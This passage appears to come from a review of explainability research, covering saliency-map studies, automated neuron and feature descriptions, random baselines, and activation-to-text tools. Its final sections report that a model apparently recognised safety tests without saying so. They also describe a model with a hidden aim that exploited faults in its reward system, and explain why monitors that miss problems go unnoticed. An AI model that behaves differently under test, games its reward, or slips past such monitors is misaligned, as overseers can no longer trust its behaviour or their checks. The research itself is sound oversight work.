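| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The figures in bold are significantly better than those for training without explanations. Grad-CAM was the best method for huskies but not for leaves, where the important features are fine veins and edges that a coarse map may blur. No method helped with the foxes. People without explanations predicted only about 60% of the fox answers, so the task may have been too hard to learn from 15 examples.

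Colin and colleagues looked for a reason and found that a common faithfulness measure, the deletion test, didn't predict which methods helped people. Some of the methods that did best on it were among the least useful. A map can also score well on this test because removing the regions it marks leaves a confusing pattern of holes, so the result doesn't show that faithful explanations are useless. The similarity of the marked regions predicted usefulness better. If the map marks the ears of both foxes, a person learns where to look but not whether the classifier responds to the ears' shape, their colour or something else. This seems a plausible explanation for the fox results, although three tasks are too few to separate it from other differences between the datasets.

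*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis by one of the same researchers, similarly concludes that attribution maps are enough to find biases in simple settings but fail in complex ones. The thesis explores two remedies. One is to train networks to imitate human explanations, which also made them more accurate. The other, CRAFT, extracts the visual concepts that a network uses and estimates how important each one is. However, Fel also shows that methods of this kind implicitly use attribution to estimate importance, so they may inherit some of its faults.

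### Maps that mark the right place

Testing people is slow, so researchers often check instead whether a saliency map overlaps the object or a region that a doctor has outlined. As in the pointing game, a good score shows that the map is plausible, not that it is faithful. *Saliency-Bench* (2023) rightly separates these alignment measures from measures of faithfulness.

Even as a measure of plausibility, overlap needs a comparison with chance. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, compared 11 networks with between 7 million and 303 million parameters, using five explanation methods. If the outlined region had *K* pixels, they took the *K* highest-ranked pixels of the map and counted what share lay inside it. A random ranking would score, on average, the share of the picture that the region covers:

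| Dataset | Average share of picture outlined | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, COVID-19 | 18.1% | 19.5–37.7% |
| Cats and dogs | 29.7% | 29.3–45.8% |
| Chest X-rays, collapsed lung | 1.4% | 0.9–3.3% |

Cedro and Chlebus point out that the collapsed-lung scores are near zero although most of the networks classified those X-rays fairly well. They suggest that the networks may use evidence outside the outlined region, but also that the regions are so small that slight errors ruin the score. The second explanation deserves more weight than one would give it from the raw scores alone, because the best collapsed-lung score is more than twice chance, while the best score for cats and dogs is only about one and a half times chance. Grad-CAM is at a particular disadvantage because its map for these convolutional networks has 7 by 7 cells, so a single cell covers about 2% of the picture,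 more than the average outlined region.

Larger networks didn't reliably produce better-placed maps. Of 90 statistical comparisons of networks from the same family, 42 showed a significant difference, and the largest network came first in only 11 of them. Most of the differences were small. Since the score measures overlap, the result doesn't show whether explanations of larger networks are more or less faithful.

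### Heat maps in the clinic

Medical studies often present maps that highlight plausible regions as a reason to trust a classifier. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps of chest X-rays and gave them an average plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5. The classifier had been right about all 100 X-rays, so the review can't show whether the maps look less plausible when the classifier is wrong.

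In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer on X-rays from one American hospital. They then tested both networks at that hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were false alarms, so a way to flag them would have been valuable.

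On 520 findings from Stanford, the highest point of the Grad-CAM map lay inside the outlined region 57.5% of the time for DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for the transformer. Radiologists scored 88.8%. Because a new hospital has no outlines to check against, the researchers also divided the share of the map's total weight that fell on the chest by the share of the picture that the chest covered. A value above 1 means the map concentrates on the chest.

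Nearly all of DenseNet-121's maps passed this mark, whether the finding was right or wrong. The next table shows how often a randomly chosen correct finding scored higher than a randomly chosen false alarm, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the table, the network's confidence means how far its score was above the threshold for reporting a finding.

| Test site, DenseNet-121 | Concentration on the chest | Network's confidence |
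|---|---|---|
| Original hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Combining confidence with map concentration did not help. The researchers fitted a detector at the original hospital, where findings with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong. In Hanoi such findings were less often wrong, so using the maps made the detector worse there. Keeping the more confident half of DenseNet-121's findings cut false alarms in Hanoi from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps cut them only to 50.3%.

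Both networks' maps passed the randomisation test, so they depended on the weights, but they still weren't useful for catching errors. The maps may still have been faithful, because a network can use the right part of the lung and misclassify the image anyway, and a faithful map of that mistake would look fine. Checking whether a map concentrates on the chest is also a much coarser test than a radiologist would apply.

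There is a further reason not to treat such a map as a second opinion. DenseNet-121 averages the responses of its last convolutional layer over all positions *u*, then adds them up with weights $w_k$ for the class. Apart from a constant, the logit is

$$S = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_u A_k(u) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_u \Bigl[\sum_k w_k A_k(u)\Bigr]$$

where $A_k(u)$ is the response of channel *k* at position *u*, and *n* is the number of positions. The expression in square brackets is the class activation map, on which Grad-CAM builds. Its average is the logit itself, so the map shows where the score came from but adds no independent evidence that the score is right.

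Heat maps may help doctors find disease. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that three radiologists' accuracy on 912 images rose from 96.7% to 99.9% with Grad-CAM heat maps, and their reading was about 25% faster. But they always read each scan first without the map and then with it, so some of the gain may come from seeing the scan twice. The maps also overlapped the tumours well, and a pointer to the tumour can help a radiologist whether or not it explains the classifier. A fairer trial would vary the order and give some radiologists a plain box around the suspected tumour instead of a heat map. If the box helped just as much, the benefit would come from showing radiologists where to look rather than from explaining the classifier's decision.

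## Automated explanations of language models

Researchers often want to explain parts of a language model as well as its answers. A large model has too many parts for people to describe by hand, so another language model often writes the descriptions. These descriptions are sentences instead of heat maps, but they can mislead in much the same way. A description can seem right because of the text chosen to test it, or because of habits of the model that wrote it.

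### Describing a neuron and scoring the description

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each neuron in the model produces a number, its activation. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2. The procedure has three steps:

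1. GPT-4 receives passages that activate a neuron, with the activation listed beside each token, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. A simulator, which is also a language model, receives the description and a passage without the activations, and predicts the activation for each token.
3. A program compares the predictions with the real activations. The closer the match, the higher the score.

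The description is therefore a testable rule, as in Fong and Vedaldi's definition, but it predicts the behaviour of one unit inside the model instead of the model's output.

The score depends on how well the predicted and real activations correlate, which leaves room for descriptions that are too broad. Take an invented neuron that responds strongly to "snow" and weakly to "frost", with the description "words for winter weather":

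| Token | Snow | fell | on | the | frost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Real activation** | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **Prediction** | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The correlation is 0.84. A passage about sleet and ice would show that the description is too broad, but a test using only high-activation passages might never include one. Bills and colleagues noticed during the project that many descriptions were too broad.

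GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. According to OpenAI's summary, just over 1,000 of the descriptions, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. Most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and people still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did. These results are from 2023, and OpenAI had already found that stronger models wrote better descriptions.

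Stronger models do not remove the other limits that OpenAI listed. The score measures a correlation in the test passages, so a description with a high score may fail on unusual text. The score also does not measure what the neuron does to the rest of the model. One neuron that responds to full stops might help the model capitalise the next word, while another might count sentences. The same description would fit both and get the same score.

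*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested these descriptions more strictly, treating each one as a claim that the neuron responds to all texts that mention a certain concept and to no others. Even the descriptions with the highest GPT-4 confidence had high error rates. The paper also proposed a second test, which changes the neuron's activation to find out whether the neuron carries the concept through the model.

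### Descriptions that hold in only one kind of text

A neuron can appear to have a clear meaning in one collection of texts and a different one in another. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model and read the ten sentences from each collection that activated a neuron most. For neuron 221, the top sentences were:

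- in questions from the website Quora, questions about the meaning of songs;
- in passages from Wikipedia, sentences that began with a date and reported an event;
- in novels, sentences in which somebody takes an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

Someone who tested only one collection would have had good reason to believe the wrong description. A simulator's score would not have helped if its test passages came from the same collection.

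To find out how common this is, two annotators judged whether sets of ten sentences shared a pattern. Some sets were the top sentences for a neuron and others were random, and the annotators did not know which were which. A third kind of set came from random directions, which are mixtures of all the neurons with randomly chosen weights.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both saw a pattern | Only one saw a pattern |
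|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| A random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Chance | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The samples are small, but random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern is no evidence that a neuron is a special unit of meaning. In about half of the randomly drawn sets, at least one annotator saw a pattern. On average, the annotators found 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four collections.

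Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences with similar content lie close together, so the ten furthest in any direction tend to be neighbours with something in common. The four collections also occupy different regions, so the furthest sentences in one need not resemble those in another. Some directions do have a more general meaning. In novels, 27% of the neuron-word pairs they tested involved a word whose frequency rose or fell steadily as the neuron's activation increased. Only 7.4% of the pairs showed this pattern in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages.

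Many researchers have concluded that single neurons are the wrong units to describe, because each one represents several unrelated concepts. Cammarata, one of the researchers behind the GPT-2 descriptions, now disagrees. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes, as a working hypothesis, that neurons looked incoherent mainly because early architectures had faults and the tools for studying them were weak. After ordinary improvements to the architecture of one image classifier, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. Such a figure is most informative when compared with the same figure for random directions, which in BERT were at least as interpretable as neurons.

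### Features in a random transformer

The usual alternative to describing neurons is to describe the features of a sparse autoencoder. This small network learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which may be active at once. A language model describes each feature in words, as GPT-4 did for neurons. EleutherAI, a research group, put the cost of describing 1.5 million features of GPT-2 at $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

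Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether the scores of such descriptions depend on what the language model has learned. The test resembles the randomisation tests on image classifiers, but here the researchers trained a new autoencoder for each randomised model. They used models from the Pythia family, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, in five versions:

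| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Untrained | All weights, as they were before training |
| Redrawn | All weights, with the mean and variance of the trained ones |
| Partly redrawn | The same, except for the weights that turn tokens into vectors and back |
| Control | The vector for each token, drawn afresh every time the token occurs |

Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the activation had dimensions, with 32 active at a time. An open language model wrote descriptions of 100 random features from each autoencoder, then used them in a test called fuzzing. In this test, the model receives passages with some tokens marked and predicts from the description whether those tokens activate the feature. The score is the probability that a correctly marked example ranks above a wrongly marked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

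In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across layers, while the control's scores stayed close to 0.5. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models. An earlier study of single-layer models also found that the scores separated trained from random models, so the failure to separate them seems to depend on model size.

In every version except the control, a token starts out as the same vector each time. The control shows that the random models' good scores come from this consistency. Random weights turn the vector into another distinctive one, so an autoencoder can find a feature for a single word even if the model has learned nothing. In the untrained model, one feature responded to the word "trainers", whether it meant tennis coaches, training equipment or shoes. Its written description mentioned people who train others,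 but also units of measurement and abbreviations. The feature is real but simple, and the description gives it more meaning than it has.

Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

$p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token *t* in its top examples. With a base-two logarithm, a feature that responds only to "trainers" has an *H* of zero, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an *H* of three. *H* rose in the later layers of the trained model, as one would expect if the features there were more abstract, but stayed low in the random models. Only the trained model had features that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

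The average score doesn't reflect this difference, because an accurate description counts the same whether the feature is trivial or interesting. The score is also a poor measure of the autoencoder's quality. In a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, a very small autoencoder reconstructed the activations much less accurately than a large one, yet its descriptions scored about the same.

Sparse autoencoders may still find what a trained model has learned. Heap and colleagues first titled their paper *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, then rightly changed the title to fault the scores. They also point out that a random network does perform a simple computation, since it passes on the structure of its input, and the autoencoder may describe that computation faithfully. The explanation "This feature responds to 'trainers'" can be true of both a random and a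 trained model, but it would be a mistake to present it as evidence of something learned.

### Findings as statistical estimates

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of its brain whose signals predicted the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many places in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. At a threshold of 5%, 200 tests of noise produce about ten false positives.

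*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem. As a demonstration, it ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a version of BERT with random weights. Several components of the activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations predicted the review's tone better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the weak correlations. The classifier's result is harder to dismiss because it is real. The classifier can predict tone because the words of a review reveal it and random weights preserve some information about the words, so its success doesn't show that BERT had computed the tone.

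The paper's remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and a comparison against models in which the claimed mechanism can't exist. The researcher runs the whole procedure on *B* randomised models and counts how many of them score at least as well as the real one. Call this number *k*. Then

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

If none of 20 randomised models matches the real one, *p* is 1/21, just under 0.05. In the paper's tests of simple classifiers trained on activations, this comparison removed some false findings and made many of the others look much smaller. It need not take much compute, since a researcher can randomise one block of layers, rotate the activations at random or shuffle the labels without training a new language model.

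The choice of comparison determines what the result shows. A model with random weights but trained word vectors shows what the words alone contribute. A partly trained model shows whether a feature appeared early or late in training. Fully random weights are the easiest to beat, so beating them is a weak test, as the paper acknowledges.

A comparison with random models also can't settle which of several explanations is right. Suppose that either of two routes through a model is enough to produce an answer. One researcher might describe the first route and another the second, and both descriptions would easily beat a random model. The paper regards this as the deeper problem, and calls a task identifiable only if a single explanation fits best. Its definition of the error is close to Fong and Vedaldi's:

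$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[D(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q))\bigr]$$

Here *q* is a question about the model $\mathfrak{C}$, $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the true answer, $S_e(q)$ is the answer that follows from explanation *e*, and *D* measures the difference between the two answers. Questions may be about interventions, such as what the model would produce with a neuron switched off. More varied questions can distinguish explanations that fitted equally well before. If several still fit, the researcher should report all of them.

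Some researchers reply that the failures are specific to particular methods and that better methods will fix them. The paper answers that most fixes so far, including random baselines, have been statistical ones that researchers introduced case by case. Researchers who judge an explanation only by its usefulness also need a comparison, as the tests of heat maps in hospitals show. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is sensible because a hunch does little harm if somebody checks it later.

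### Turning activations into text

Newer tools describe the model's whole internal state at one token instead of one neuron or feature at a time. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models for this at the AI company Anthropic. The verbaliser turns an activation vector *h* into a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and produces a vector $\hat h$ that should match the original. Training rewards both for a high share of explained variance:

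$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation, so a reconstructor that always returned the average would score zero. The finished systems scored 0.6 to 0.8.

This method again treats explanation as prediction, but text can score well without being true or even readable. Early versions sometimes produced garbled text while their scores rose. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude, Anthropic's language model, which had been asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking" at a given point in a text. This stage alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. It also trained the verbaliser to write plausible accounts of a model's thoughts, and the researchers acknowledge that it introduced unknown biases.

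If the two models had developed a private code, rewording the texts should have destroyed the information in them. Paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so there was little sign of a code.

Statements about the input are easy to check, and many were false. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. General themes were more reliable than details, and statements that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true. Deleting a true statement damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so a user can't rely on the score to decide which statements to believe. The reconstructions improved during training, but the rate of false statements stayed roughly level.

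People mostly want these tools for statements about what the model represents but doesn't write, and those are much harder to verify. One test is to edit the explanation and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet, the explanation suggested that it had already chosen the rhyme "rabbit". The researchers changed the explanation to refer to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. The edit worked about half of the time. This is good evidence that the explanation captured something that influences the rhyme, but not that every statement in it was right.

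Researchers can also look for independent evidence. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The texts referred to Russian long before the answer began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples. They then found examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

The most important use so far concerns models that recognise a safety test without mentioning it. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and flagged the response if the explanation for any of those tokens referred to a test. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing tests. They flagged more than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 sets of test questions, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. Making the questions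 more realistic lowered the rate of flagged responses or left it unchanged in all 11 sets where they tried it.

These results are consistent with the model recognising the tests, but a verbaliser that merely recognised the style of exam questions could produce some of them. The method also missed cases in a scenario that tempts the model to commit blackmail, where it flagged fewer responses than could be identified from the model's own written comments, probably because the 50 tokens seldom fell near those comments. The choice of layer also matters. In a model with a deliberately hidden aim, texts from a layer near the middle revealed that the model was exploiting known faults in its reward system, but texts from a later layer did not. Finding nothing at one layer is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

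Other tools output single words instead of paragraphs. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe preliminary work on one that averages gradients over many positions in a text to find which concepts an intermediate layer represents. Noisy gradients at some positions spoil the average, so the new version learns to discard those positions and also filters out spurious words. It found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did. But filtering can make a list of words more plausible without making it more accurate, so testing the tool on known reasoning steps is more important than judging how sensible the list looks.

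According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic regularly uses monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but its interpretability team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Investigators can check a false alarm against the transcript and other evidence, but they have no reason to investigate when a monitor misses a problem. The team has moved from trying to explain a network's whole mechanism to work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that recent models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more.
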